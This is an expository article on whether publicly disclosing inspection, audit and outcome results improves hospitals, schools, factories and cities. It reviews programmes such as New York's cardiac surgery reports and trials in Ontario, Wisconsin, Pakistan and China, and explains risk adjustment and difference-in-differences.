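# Public disclosure of inspection and audit results as a mechanism of improvement

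## What gets published and how it could lead to improvement

Public disclosure of inspection and audit results means publishing how a named hospital, school, factory or company performed, instead of telling only the organisation itself. Governments run most such programmes. Employers, newspapers and charities run others, and some groups now publish assessments of the companies that build the most capable AI models. Publishers sometimes appeal to the public's right to know, but usually they also hope that disclosure will lead the organisations to improve. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) traces the publication of hospital results back to Florence Nightingale's analyses of death rates in the nineteenth century. Critics at the time raised much the same objections as critics do now: bad data, too little allowance for how sick the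 patients were, and hospitals turning away risky cases to protect their figures. Nightingale kept in mind that "reports are not self executive", meaning that someone has to act on them.

In an inspection, outsiders visit an organisation and check what they find against a list of requirements. In an audit, they check its records or claims against evidence. Either can produce a list of faults, a grade or a score. Many published results come from neither, since a state can compute a hospital's death rate or a school's exam passes without sending anyone. Researchers tend to study all of these together because all of them link a published result to a named organisation.

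Prang, Maritz and colleagues (2021), in *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals' performance*, distinguish measures of structure, process and outcome. Structure measures describe what an organisation has, such as nursing hours per resident. Process measures describe what staff did, such as the share of patients who got a recommended drug. Outcome measures describe what happened to people, such as deaths within 30 days. A report can include more than one kind. For example, the New York State Department of Health's *Public Report & Risk-adjusted Mortality* gives each hospital's rates for key steps in treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, alongside its death rate. Process measures are fair to staff because staff control the steps of treatment directly, but a step that is easy to count can do little for the patient. Deaths matter to everyone,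 but they also depend on how ill the patients were on arrival and, in a small hospital, on luck.

### Three choices in the design

Whoever sets up a programme has to decide who sees the results. Managers who receive a confidential report can act on it or ignore it without anyone outside the organisation knowing. Publishing the report makes it available to everyone, but few people will read a table on an obscure web page.

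Publication can be compulsory or voluntary. Prang and colleagues note that in Australia, public hospitals must report to a national website called MyHospitals, while private hospitals can choose whether to. When reporting is voluntary, organisations with poor results have a reason to stay out, so those that take part may look better than the field as a whole.

The data can come from inspectors or from the organisation itself. Inspectors are expensive and see only what is happening during their visit. An organisation that reports on itself can cover every day of the year at little public cost, but it has an interest in the results, so its figures are about as trustworthy as the checks behind them. Data from either source may or may not be published. For example, a law can require a factory to publish figures that nobody else has measured, while an inspector's report may never be read by anyone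 outside the organisations involved.

### Four programmes

New York's Cardiac Surgery Reporting System covers coronary artery bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around blocked arteries of the heart. The state health department set it up in 1989 with guidance from a committee of independent surgeons and cardiologists, according to the University at Albany's *Cardiac Quality Improvement Initiative*. Hospitals tell the state whether each bypass patient died and which of roughly 40 conditions, such as kidney failure or an earlier heart attack, the patient already had. The state validates the data and calculates a death rate adjusted for those conditions. In 1990 it published the 1989 figures for each hospital. The newspaper *Newsday* then sued for figures on individual surgeons. Officials resisted because each year's figures were based on few operations, Chassin, Hannan and DeBuono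 (1996) recount in *M.D.'s Describe Concerns About Public Release of Outcome Statistics*. The annual reports now cover individual physicians as well. They identify statistical outliers but do not rank anyone, Bevan and Hamblin point out.

Anyone choosing an American nursing home can look it up on a federal website. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that oversees public health insurance for older and poorer Americans, launched the site in 1998. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, CMS began piloting new quality indicators in six states in April 2002 and planned to extend them to the whole country that November. Star ratings followed in December 2008, when CMS (2008) gave each of about 15,800 homes between one and five stars. The ratings are based on inspections, staffing and quality measures. State inspectors arrive unannounced about once a year,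 stay several days, and grade each fault by severity and spread. On the scale in CMS's *Design for Care Compare Nursing Home Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2023), an isolated fault with the potential for more than minimal harm adds 4 points, and a widespread one that puts residents in immediate jeopardy adds 150; more points mean a worse score. The staffing rating uses payroll data from the homes, and the quality-measures rating uses insurance claims and the homes' own assessments of residents. Families see an overall rating and a separate one for each of the three areas. CMS's *Five-Star Quality Rating System* describes five-star quality as "much above average", so the stars compare a home with others and do not certify that it is good enough.

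The Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) followed two chemical accidents. A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984, and a leak at a Union Carbide facility in West Virginia sent more than a hundred residents to hospital the next August. Congress passed a disclosure law in October 1986. The law requires the owners and operators of certain facilities to report every year how much of each listed chemical they release, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) *Original TRI Regulations*. The first reports covered 1987 and were due on 1 July 1988. EPA's *TRI Program Milestones* (2015) counts over 74,000 reports from more than 19,000 manufacturing facilities. The agency published its first national summary in June 1989. Facilities supply their own figures, and the reporting rule does not limit their emissions. The Regulatory Review's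 *Toxics Release Inventory* names neighbours, consumers and environmental activists as the intended readers. EPA's *What is the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) Program* states that the goal is to let citizens hold companies and local governments to account.

In November 1992 the British government published school performance tables showing each school's results at GCSE, the exams that pupils take at about 16, and at A and AS level, which come later. According to Hansard (1992), the record of Parliament, the tables covered every state-funded school and those independent schools that volunteered; inclusion became compulsory for independent schools in 1993. Hansard also records that John Patten, the education secretary, had the local tables sent to all parents then choosing a secondary school, and that anyone else could have them free. The results were not adjusted for what pupils already knew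 when they arrived, although Patten proposed to add a measure that did this from 1995. Inspectors' reports on schools were a separate scheme, which started in September 1993. The yearly tables covered England and Wales, as Tes' *A more sophisticated class of benchmark* describes, until the Welsh government dropped them after devolution.

### Three pathways from publication to improvement

Publishing a death rate improves surgery only if it leads someone to act, and Berwick, James and Coye (2003) described two ways this could happen. In the selection pathway, people use the results to choose better providers. In the change pathway, providers see their own results and alter what they do. In *Hospital Performance Reports*, Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2005) set out a third, the reputation pathway, in which providers improve to protect their public image, whether or not they lose patients. Each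 pathway involves several steps and fails if any one of them does not happen.

For selection to make providers better, all of the following must hold:

1. The measure is valid, so that a better score means better care.
2. The figures are accurate, and the comparison is fair to providers with difficult cases.
3. Users see the results before they choose.
4. They can tell the good providers from the bad, and believe what they read.
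5. A better provider is within reach, has room, and is one that their doctor or insurer will accept.
6. Enough of them move for the provider to feel the loss.
7. The provider connects the loss with its quality of care.
8. It has the staff, money and skill to improve.

Selection, in which users move to better providers, can do some good even before any provider improves. Suppose 100 patients move from a hospital where 5% of patients die to one where 3% do, and these rates apply to them. About two more of them would survive. If selection is at work, market shares should shift towards high scorers after publication, with larger shifts where users have alternatives nearby and none for a hospital with no rival within fifty miles.

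The change pathway does not need the public. It requires a valid measure, and the people who run the service have to see the result and accept it. They must learn something new from it, in enough detail to know where to look. Professional pride must be enough to motivate them, and the organisation must be able to improve. Berwick and colleagues thought the main obstacle was that health care lacked the organisational and professional capacity to lead change. In the selection pathway, they thought it was that those choosing services lacked the skill, knowledge and motivation to use the data.

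Under Bevan and Hamblin's test, if the change pathway is strong, organisations that receive a private report should improve as much as those whose results are published. Prang and colleagues draw the boundary between change and selection differently. They link the two through the provider's wish to keep its market share, which makes change less purely professional than in Bevan and Hamblin's account.

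Concern for reputation can drive improvement only if the results are public and widely seen, and readers can quickly pick out the poor performers. Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003) argue in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* that a "public" report without these features may not motivate anybody. Managers must also care what readers think and expect a later report in which an improvement would show, and the organisation must be able to improve. An invalid measure can embarrass a hospital as much as a valid one if people believe it, and managers will then work on the score, which may have little to do with the care.

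If public disclosure works through reputation, it should produce more improvement than private reporting, with the extra improvement concentrated among organisations with bad scores, and market shares should not change. Hibbard and colleagues designed a study in Wisconsin that could distinguish this pattern from those expected from other pathways. An employers' cooperative published ratings of 24 hospitals, and the researchers randomly assigned the state's other 98 general hospitals to receive either a private report or none. They also compared each publicly rated hospital's share of patients before and after publication.

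The pathways can overlap, as Hibbard and colleagues acknowledge. A hospital with a damaged reputation may later lose patients or struggle to recruit doctors, an effect close to selection. The four programmes also rely on different pathways. School tables were meant to work through selection, and Hansard records Patten calling informed choice by parents "a valuable force for good in education". A family living beside a chemical plant can't choose a different one without moving house, so the Toxics Release Inventory has to work mostly through embarrassment and local pressure, or through managers' surprise at their own totals.

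### Risk adjustment

A fair comparison of outcomes has to correct for how difficult the cases were. For example, two hypothetical hospitals might each have 500 heart-surgery patients, in a state where 1% of low-risk and 6% of high-risk patients die.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patients | 400 | 100 |
| High-risk patients | 100 | 400 |
| Actual deaths | 14 (2.8%) | 20 (4.0%) |
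| Expected deaths | 4 + 6 = 10 | 1 + 24 = 25 |
| Actual ÷ expected | 1.4 | 0.8 |

A has a lower raw death rate than B but a higher risk-adjusted one. A had 14 deaths, where the state's usual rates imply 10 for its patients, and B had 20, where they imply 25. A statistician multiplies each ratio of actual to expected deaths by the state's overall death rate to express it as a risk-adjusted rate. If the overall rate is 3%, the risk-adjusted rates are 4.2% for A and 2.4% for B.

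Real models use many conditions instead of two risk groups, but they work the same way, and they too can correct only for what was recorded. If B's patients are frailer in some unrecorded way, B will look worse than it is. If A's staff record more illnesses per patient than other hospitals do, A's expected deaths go up and its adjusted rate comes down, even though nobody's care has changed.

### Why a fall after publication proves little

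If deaths fall after a state starts to publish death rates, publication may not be the cause. Hibbard and colleagues observed in 2003 that most studies had done little more than measure performance before and after a release, which does not rule out other explanations. Surgical technique and drugs improve anyway, and chance also plays a part. A hospital at the bottom of a table has often had a bad year on top of any underlying problems, so its next year will probably be better even if it changes nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it makes any programme that singles out the worst performers look more effective than it is.

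The remedy is a comparison group of similar organisations whose results were not published during the same years. The usual calculation, difference-in-differences, uses four numbers. In this example, they are invented figures for deaths per 100 operations.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that starts to publish | 4.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| States that do not | 4.2 | 3.6 | −0.6 |

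The estimated effect of publication is −1.0 − (−0.6) = −0.4 percentage points, or four fewer deaths per 1,000 operations. A simple before-and-after study would have estimated ten fewer deaths per 1,000.

The estimate depends on the assumption that, without publication, the first state would have followed the same trend as the others. Nobody can observe that directly. Researchers can check whether the trends were parallel in earlier years, which helps, but it does not rule out the effect of another reform introduced in the same year as the report card. Hospitals in the comparison states may also hear of the scheme and improve in case they are next, which would make the estimate too small. Subtraction also does not correct for changes that publication causes in how people fill in the forms, since all four numbers come from those forms.

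The Toxics Release Inventory has no figures from before disclosure began to compare with later ones, because the law that made factories publish their releases also created the national figures.

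## Controlled experiments with published ratings

The most reliable comparison group is one chosen at random. If researchers randomly choose which organisations to rate publicly, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody has measured. Such experiments are rare, which Tu, Donovan and colleagues (2009), in *Effectiveness of Public Report Cards for Improving the Quality of Cardiac Care*, attribute to reluctant participants and a lack of interest from funders.

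### Heart care in Ontario and Quebec

The EFFECT trial included 86 hospital corporations in Ontario. The researchers randomly assigned 44 to have their report cards published in January 2004 and 42 to have theirs published in September 2005. They launched the first report at a press conference, and 103 television, radio and newspaper stories followed. They put the second online without a press release. They measured care for patients admitted between the two releases, from April 2004 to March 2005. Five corporations dropped out, leaving 42 in the early group and 39 in the late group.

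The report cards covered 12 process measures for heart attacks, such as giving aspirin within six hours of arrival, and six for heart failure. The primary outcome for each condition was a composite score, the percentage of all needed steps that staff carried out. Nurses employed by the researchers collected the data from patients' charts, so hospitals had little opportunity to inflate their own results.

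| | Early group | Delayed group | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack composite | 57.4% → 65.6% | 56.5% → 63.6% | +1.5 (−2.2 to 5.1) |
| Heart failure composite | 54.8% → 54.6% | 51.8% → 53.6% | +0.6 (−4.5 to 5.7) |
| Heart attack deaths within 30 days | 11.7% → 9.8% | 12.2% → 12.2% | −2.5 (−4.9 to −0.1) |
| Heart failure deaths within 30 days | 11.3% → 9.6% | 10.4% → 10.6% | −1.1 (−3.2 to 0.9) |

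Neither composite improved significantly more in the early group. The researchers calculated that the trial had an 84% chance of detecting a five-point difference. A large effect on these measures is therefore unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a gain of two or three points.

The result for heart attack deaths looks much more impressive, since 2.5 points is about a fifth of the death rate, but deaths were a secondary outcome, one of many. The trial made 22 such comparisons, covering 18 individual process measures and four main death rates (two conditions, at 30 days and at one year). At the usual 5% threshold, each has a one-in-20 chance of looking significant when there is no real effect. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95²², or about 68%. Three of the 22 passed the threshold, all in favour of the early group, which is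 more than chance would usually produce. However, the tests are not independent, because they compare the same two sets of hospitals, and the result for deaths only just passed (P = 0.045).

Measured care barely differed between the groups, so it is also hard to see how the report cards could have prevented so many deaths. Tu and colleagues suggest that many local changes together produced the effect. For example, ten early hospitals reported that they had begun to let emergency doctors give clot-dissolving drugs without consulting a specialist. Yet at follow-up, emergency doctors made the decision to give these drugs in 84% of cases in the early group and 86% in the delayed group.

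However, the design may have hidden a real effect. The delayed hospitals knew that researchers were measuring their care, and they saw the news coverage of the first release. In a survey, 47% of them reported starting at least one initiative on heart attack care in response to a report card that did not include them, compared with 73% of the early hospitals. The heart attack composite rose by 8.2 points in the early group and 7.1 points in the delayed group. If the prospect of publication caused part of both gains, subtracting one from the other removed that part. Its size cannot be determined from this trial, because treatment may have been improving anyway. The trial also tested only a single release, and its figures came from patients who had been in hospital roughly three to five years earlier.

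In Quebec, a trial known as AFFECT gave hospitals feedback without publicity. McGill University's *Hospital 'report cards' found not effective for quality improvement* (2005) describes how Christine Beck and colleagues randomly assigned 38 hospitals to immediately receive a confidential report on their heart attack care, and another 38 to wait 14 months. The main measure was the percentage of elderly survivors who filled a prescription for a beta-blocker, a drug that eases the load on the heart, within 30 days of leaving hospital. The two groups ended up with similar rates, as well as similar death rates, lengths of stay and readmissions.

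AFFECT is evidence against the change pathway, in which providers improve because they have seen their own results. Its main weakness is that its reports were based on administrative records, which Beck's team thought doctors might have dismissed as invalid or irrelevant. The use of these records also makes it hard to learn about the effect of publicity by comparing AFFECT with EFFECT, which used data from patients' charts.

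### Public and private reports in Wisconsin

The Wisconsin study by Hibbard and colleagues directly compared public reports, private reports and no report. Its main weakness is that the publicly reported hospitals were those in the area served by the employers' cooperative that published the report, *QualityCounts*, rather than a random selection. The three groups did not differ significantly beforehand in size or scores, but the cooperative's earlier work on quality may have made its hospitals more ready to respond.

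*QualityCounts* came out in autumn 2001 as an insert in the Madison newspaper, and employers sent copies to their workers' homes. It listed the best hospitals at the top, highlighted in colour. About nine months later the researchers asked all the hospitals what they were doing to improve. They then compared the hospitals' results from the two years after publication with earlier ones. Most of the evidence comes from obstetrics, because scores varied most there.

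| | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of obstetric improvement activities, out of 7 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Average number of cardiac improvement activities, out of 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Low scorers in obstetrics working to reduce bleeding after delivery | 88% | 27% | 9% |
| Low scorers in obstetrics still worse than expected two years later | 1 of 8 | two-thirds of 15 | almost two-thirds of 12 |

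The figures for bleeding are the most striking. Low-scoring hospitals that received a private report were also told about their obstetric results, but few of them acted. However, the hospitals described their own activities, and the researchers did not survey them before the report came out because they feared alerting them to the issue.

The later clinical results also favored public reporting, but they are fragile. In a second analysis, which weighted hospitals by size and by the precision of their scores, Hibbard and colleagues found that hospitals with public and private reports had improved by about the same amount, and both by more than those with no report. One large regional hospital, the only one in the public group whose rating fell, accounted for most of the difference between the two analyses. With that hospital excluded, the public group again improved the most (P = 0.02). Because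 this result depends on leaving out one hospital, it is not strong evidence that publicity adds anything to private feedback.

Changes in record-keeping could also explain some of the improvement. The scores came from the state's inpatient records, which depend on how hospitals code each case. When the researchers asked publicly rated hospitals how they expected their scores to rise, 62% mentioned efforts to improve quality, but 15% said changes in coding would be the only reason.

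If publicity helped, it probably worked through reputation. The researchers examined 2,234 hospital stays and found that patients had not shifted towards highly rated hospitals or away from poorly rated ones. Hospital leaders had not expected them to. But people remembered the results. Of those exposed to the report, 63% could name a low-rated hospital soon afterwards and 46% could two years later, compared with 40% of respondents before publication.

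### Giving users the figures directly

Patients in Wisconsin could not easily change hospitals, because most doctors in the area worked with only one and changing hospitals usually meant changing doctors. Two American trials tested whether people would choose differently if they were given the figures early enough.

Gourevitch, Mehrotra and colleagues (2019), in *Does Comparing Cesarean Delivery Rates Influence Women's Choice of Obstetric Hospital?*, recruited 18,293 users of two fertility and pregnancy apps. All of them could read an article about why hospitals' caesarean rates matter. A random half also saw the rates of the ten nearest hospitals, coloured green if the hospital met a national target and red if it did not. Women who saw the rates were more likely to say that they had looked at such figures when choosing a hospital (44.5% against 33.9%), but about the same share reported choosing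 one that met the target (6.8% against 7.0%). Both of these last percentages are low partly because two-thirds of the women never reported a hospital, and the researchers counted them as not having chosen one that met the target. Women could open the comparison only once and could not save it.

Mehrotra, Wolfberg and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of an educational program and decision tool on choice of maternity hospital*, tried again with 120,621 people. This time the app converted caesarean rates into one to five stars, and users could return to it. During pregnancy, those offered the star ratings chose hospitals rated about 0.4 stars higher than those chosen by the other group, but the hospitals where they gave birth were rated only about 0.1 stars higher. In both groups, 31.4% reported having a caesarean. Only about one participant in ten reported a choice during pregnancy, and 83% of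 those offered the star ratings never opened the tool, so the trial is better evidence of how few people look at ratings than of how ratings affect those who study them.

Both trials tested only the selection pathway. Hospitals had no reason to change, because their rates were already available elsewhere and few of their patients were taking part.

School report cards in Pakistan had a much larger effect. *Report Cards* (Andrabi, Das and Khwaja, 2017) studied 112 villages in Punjab province, each with several schools, at least one of them private. Children rarely went to school outside their village, so each village was its own small market. The researchers tested about 12,000 children in English, Urdu and mathematics in 2004. They then held meetings in a randomly chosen half of the villages to give parents and schools a two-page card. One page showed the child's scores and the other each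 village school's average. They also announced that they would test again a year later.

By then, average test scores had risen by 0.11 standard deviations more in the report-card villages than in the others, a 42% larger gain. Private school fees were 17% lower, and primary enrolment was 3 percentage points higher. Most of the gain in private schools came from those with low initial scores, which improved by 0.31 standard deviations, while those with high initial scores did not change. Government schools gained 0.09 standard deviations, although they charge no fees and rarely close. Parents had more contact with schools after the cards went out, and Andrabi and colleagues think this put pressure on government teachers.

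Economic theory can explain why fees might fall as teaching improves. Suppose, hypothetically, that good teaching costs a school 1,000 rupees per child and poor teaching 700, and that half of all parents would notice if a school charged for good teaching but delivered poor. A school that cheats saves 300 rupees on each child whose parents do not notice, but loses its whole profit on each child whose parents notice and leave. Honesty is therefore at least as profitable as cheating only if the profit on good teaching is at least 300 rupees per child, which means a fee of at least 1,300. If report cards raise the share of parents who would notice to three-quarters, the profit needed falls to 100 rupees and the fee to 1,100. Good schools can therefore charge less once parents have a way to check quality. In line with the theory, fees fell most at private schools with high initial scores.

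In the Pakistani villages, unlike in the American trials, parents had several schools within reach, a low-scoring private school risked losing its income, and everyone knew that a second round of results was coming. The main weakness is that the researchers measured improvement with the same kind of test whose results they had just publicised. Schools could have raised their scores partly by spending more time on the three tested subjects. The cards also gave parents private information about their own child, so the trial did not isolate the effect of publishing schools' averages.

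### Ratings of cities and factories in China and India

Since 2008 the Institute of Public and Environmental Affairs, a Chinese environmental group, has rated how well city governments obey national rules on disclosing pollution information. A city earns points for putting inspection records, factory emissions and responses to complaints on its website, even if the contents are unflattering. The central government had already singled out the first rated cities for pollution control and given them special targets and resources, so comparing them with other cities could not show the rating's effect.

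The researchers therefore worked with the group on 50 cities that nobody had rated before. They paired cities with similar levels of disclosure and randomly chose one of each pair for public rating from 2015. They scored the other 25 in secret, so these control cities, unlike the delayed hospitals in Ontario, did not know they were being scored. Anderson and colleagues reported in 2019 that the public ratings raised disclosure by about seven points on a 100-point scale in the first year. The difference persisted in the second year, though with weaker statistical support (P = 0.06).

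In *Transparency by Chinese cities reduces pollution violations and improves air quality*, Liu, Buntaine and colleagues (2025) followed the same cities until 2020. Compared with the control cities, the rated ones had 37% fewer days on which a monitored factory broke its emission limits, although that estimate is noisy. Average levels of PM2.5, the fine particles that do most harm to health, fell by 3.7 micrograms per cubic metre, or 9.6%. Factories with many earlier violations accounted for the improvement in compliance. The researchers looked for signs that factories were switching off monitors or tampering with readings and found none. Satellite measurements agreed with those from the ground.

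City governments seem to have done this by stepping up enforcement. Inspections were 90% more frequent in the rated cities, though the inspection data begin only in 2017, after the ratings had started. Online searches about pollution did not increase. Officials may have been responding to the central government, or to fear of public attention, even though that attention never came.

The direction of these results is more convincing than their size. Each group had only 25 cities, and the researchers had picked cities they expected to respond. The effect on air quality is also surprisingly large. Industry outside the power sector produced about 32% of China's PM2.5 in 2010, so its emissions would have had to drop by about 30% to account for the entire fall. That is a large drop to result from a seven-point change in a disclosure index. Chance and tighter control of other sources may also have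 contributed.

EPIC India's *Information Disclosure to Improve Environmental Regulation* describes a trial of a factory rating scheme launched in the Indian state of Maharashtra in June 2017. The scheme covered large plants in industries such as cement, chemicals and textiles. The state's regulator rated plants on its own pollution tests and published the ratings. Just under 1,000 plants were eligible, and the first to enter were chosen at random. According to IGC's *Clearing the air*, the plan was also to choose at random which plants' ratings would be published and which would be shared only with the plant. Randomizing publication would fix the main flaw of the Wisconsin study. EPIC India's summary does not report the scheme's effect on emissions, so the trial does not yet provide evidence on whether disclosure reduces them.

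### Why hospitals and cities may have responded differently

The standard summary of the evidence in health care is Cochrane's 2018 review of the public release of performance data. It includes 12 studies from searches up to June 2017, four of them randomised trials. The reviewers concluded that publication may make little or no difference to what patients choose or how providers perform, but may slightly improve some outcomes for patients. They rated the evidence for all these findings as low-certainty, meaning that the true effects could be quite different. The finding on providers' performance came from a single study of 82 providers. The studies varied too much in setting, illness and form of publication for the reviewers to combine their results, and none had evidence on harmful side effects. The reviewers judged the evidence inadequate to guide policy.

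EFFECT and the Chinese experiment may have had different results partly because researchers ran the trials differently. In Ontario the comparison hospitals knew about the study and many reacted to it, while the Chinese control cities did not. EFFECT measured care for one year, starting three months after publication. Air quality in the rated Chinese cities took about a year to improve, and the researchers tracked it for five years. They also chose cities that were likely to respond, whereas EFFECT invited every Ontario hospital that treated enough patients.

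The tasks differed as well. A city could raise its disclosure score by posting documents it was already required to publish, and the group issued new ratings every year. Ontario's hospitals received one report on 18 steps of care, and most of those that responded worked on only a few. That could help some patients without changing the average across all 18.

The effect of publishing ratings may depend most on whether anyone who uses them has power over the rated organisations. Chinese city governments can send inspectors into factories, and they answer to a central government that wants cleaner air. Hospitals in Ontario decided for themselves how to respond to their report cards, and a patient having a heart attack cannot compare hospitals.

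## Deaths after heart surgery in New York

The best-known evidence that publishing death rates saves lives is observational. In 1994 Edward Hannan and colleagues reported in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that risk-adjusted deaths after bypass surgery in New York fell 41% between 1989, when the state set up its Cardiac Surgery Reporting System, and 1992. Researchers still rely on that figure. In *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026) call Hannan's study one of the most influential in the field and take it as a sign that publication may encourage hospitals to improve.

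Within a few years, some critics doubted that deaths had fallen by so much. Others accepted the decline but pointed out that deaths were also falling in places that did not publish results.

### How far deaths fell

The crude death rate fell about half as much as the adjusted one. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* (Campanella, Vukovic and colleagues, 2016), a review of 27 studies, gives both rates. The last row of this table is calculated from them.

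| New York, all bypass patients | 1989 | 1992 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude death rate | 3.52% | 2.78% | −21% |
| Risk-adjusted death rate | 4.17% | 2.45% | −41% |
| Expected deaths, as a multiple of the average for the period | 0.84 | 1.13 | +34% |

The figures in the last row are the crude rate divided by the adjusted rate, which gives the expected death rate relative to the average. According to the state's model, patients in 1992 should have died at a rate 34% higher than patients in 1989. Their actual death rate was 21% lower, so the adjusted rate fell by 41%.

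The size of the improvement therefore depends on whether bypass patients really became a third riskier in three years. Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1995 that much of the change came from how hospitals recorded illness. Between 1989 and 1991, the recorded share of patients with chronic lung disease more than doubled, and the share with heart failure more than quadrupled. The patients themselves are unlikely to have changed so quickly, and hospitals had a motive to record more illness because it lowered their adjusted death rate.

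They need not have been cheating, because the form was new in 1989, and staff who skipped a box that year and filled it in two years later would have created the same illusion. If staff missed illnesses in 1989, the model would have predicted too few deaths for that year, which would help explain why the adjusted rate for 1989 is so much higher than the crude one. Part of the 41% is an artefact, whether the cause was cheating or incomplete forms.

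The size of the true improvement is uncertain. It was 21% if none of the rise in recorded risk was real, and 41% if all of it was. At least some of the rise was probably real, because Peterson, DeLong and colleagues also found that New York's patients were becoming riskier to operate on in *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling* (1998), which used data from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans.

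Deaths not adjusted for patients' risk can also fall because surgeons turn away the sickest patients. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) concluded in *Is More Information Better?* that report cards had left sicker patients worse off.

Hannan's team also divided the hospitals into three groups by their initial performance. The adjusted death rate fell from 7.12% to 2.77% in the worst group, from 4.24% to 2.51% in the middle group and from 2.72% to 2.19% in the best. Regression to the mean must account for some of the fall in the worst group, but it should also have raised the best group's rate, which instead fell by about a fifth. Luck therefore can't explain the statewide improvement, although better recording of patients' illnesses could explain part of it in all three groups.

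### Massachusetts and the rest of the country

Massachusetts, which borders New York, published no results for heart surgery in the early 1990s. Ghali, Ash and colleagues, in *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery* (1997), followed patients at all 12 non-federal hospitals in the state that performed it. Crude mortality after bypass operations fell from 4.7% in 1990 to 3.5% in 1992 and 3.3% in 1994. After risk adjustment, mortality was 35% lower in 1992 than in 1990, and 42% lower in 1994. Ghali and colleagues concluded that Massachusetts, without statewide reporting of outcomes, had improved about as much as New York.

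Peterson and colleagues compared New York with the whole country and reached a more favourable conclusion. Among Medicare patients, deaths within 30 days of a bypass operation fell by 33% in New York between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationally. By 1992 New York had the lowest risk-adjusted death rate of any state.

| | Period | Fall in crude rate | Fall in adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
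| New York, all patients | 1989–92 | 21% | 41% |
| Massachusetts, all patients | 1990–92 | 26% | 35% |
| New York, Medicare patients | 1987–92 | 33% | 42% |
| National comparison, Medicare patients | 1987–92 | 19% | 26% |

The adjusted falls in death rates for Medicare patients come from compounding average yearly declines of 10.3% in New York and 5.8% in the rest of the country. Campanella and colleagues take these yearly figures from Peterson's study.

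The Medicare comparison is the best reply to Green and Wintfeld. A crude death rate does not depend on which illnesses hospitals record, and New York's fell faster than the nation's. Peterson's team also counted deaths within 30 days, whereas the state counted deaths in hospital, which a hospital can reduce by sending dying patients elsewhere. However, the comparison covers only patients aged 65 and over, and it starts in 1987, two years before New York collected any data. If New York's death rate was already falling faster than other states' in those two years, less of the improvement was due to the programme.

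Ghali and colleagues also looked at crude Medicare death rates, and judged the trends in New York, Massachusetts, northern New England and the country as a whole to be generally similar. The two teams therefore interpreted similar data differently. Part of the reason may be that Massachusetts is too small for a precise comparison. Its surgeons performed 23,020 bypass operations between January 2002 and September 2007, or about 4,000 a year, according to *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system*. If they did roughly as many in 1990 and 1992, the state's true fall in crude mortality could have been anywhere from about 7% to 40%, given chance variation alone. That range includes New York's 21% as well as much smaller falls.

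Massachusetts also began with a higher crude rate, which left more room to improve, and its surgeons may have reacted to what they read about New York. The Massachusetts comparison therefore shows that a large fall could happen without publication, but it can't show that publication had no effect. The national comparison is better for estimating New York's lead because it averages over many more hospitals.

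The Massachusetts figures also shed light on coding. Risk-adjusted mortality there fell more than crude mortality, so expected deaths must have risen, by about 15% in two years. In New York they rose by 34% in three years. The comparison is rough because the two states used different records and models. Still, recorded risk rose even in Massachusetts, where no report card rewarded hospitals for it, and New York's faster rise is what one would expect if the report card added an incentive.

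Massachusetts later began to publish results itself, for both hospitals and surgeons, using data from 2002 onwards. To guard against the problem Green and Wintfeld found, reviewers check by hand every case with an adverse outcome and a sample of the others, so a hospital can't easily add illnesses to the record of a patient who died. Massachusetts is a poor test of whether New York's success can be repeated, because bypass surgery had become safer nationwide before the state published anything.

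### What New York's hospitals did

A 1994 paper by Stanley Dziuban and colleagues describes how one poorly rated hospital responded to its rating. Staff traced the excess deaths to emergency patients and began to stabilise them before operating. A hospital could miss such a fault for years without a comparison, since emergency patients often die and each death has its own explanation. According to Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004), in *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, Dziuban's team attributed the improvement to concern for patients and for the hospital's reputation, and thought money played little part.

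Something similar happened much later at Long Island Jewish Medical Center, a 583-bed teaching hospital. In 2006 its leaders noticed that its death rates for heart valve operations were significantly above the state average in the reporting system, and they then ordered an evaluation of the whole cardiac surgery programme, according to *Journey to top performance* (2015). In both hospitals the useful thing was a fair comparison with other hospitals, which the state could have supplied in a confidential letter.

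Changes in which surgeons operated also contributed to the fall in deaths. *The Decline in Coronary Artery Bypass Graft Surgery Mortality* (Hannan, Kumar and colleagues, 1995) covers all 57,187 patients who had a bypass operation and no other heart surgery in New York from 1989 to 1992. Risk-adjusted mortality fell by 60% among surgeons who did 50 or fewer operations a year, and by 34% among those who did more than 150. In the low-volume group, some surgeons with high death rates left and those new to the system did markedly better, while those who kept operating at low volumes improved little.

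These departures can explain only a small part of the fall in the statewide death rate. Low-volume surgeons treated 7.6% of patients in 1989 and 5.7% in 1992. Even if their death rate had been ten percentage points higher than other surgeons', moving 1.9% of patients to those surgeons would have lowered the state's rate by only 0.19 points, whereas the adjusted rate fell by 1.72 points. Hannan and colleagues likewise found that shifts of patients from low-volume to high-volume surgeons could not explain the overall decline. Most of it must have come from better results among surgeons who were already performing most of the operations.

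Cutler and colleagues studied the hospitals with most reason to respond, those the state had marked as significantly worse than average. Using data for 1991 to 1999, they compared these hospitals' death rates before and after the state first marked them, allowing for the yearly trend across all New York hospitals. Their adjusted death rate averaged 3.82% before the state marked them. In the 12 months after, it was 1.2 percentage points lower than the trend would predict, and it stayed about as low for two more years.

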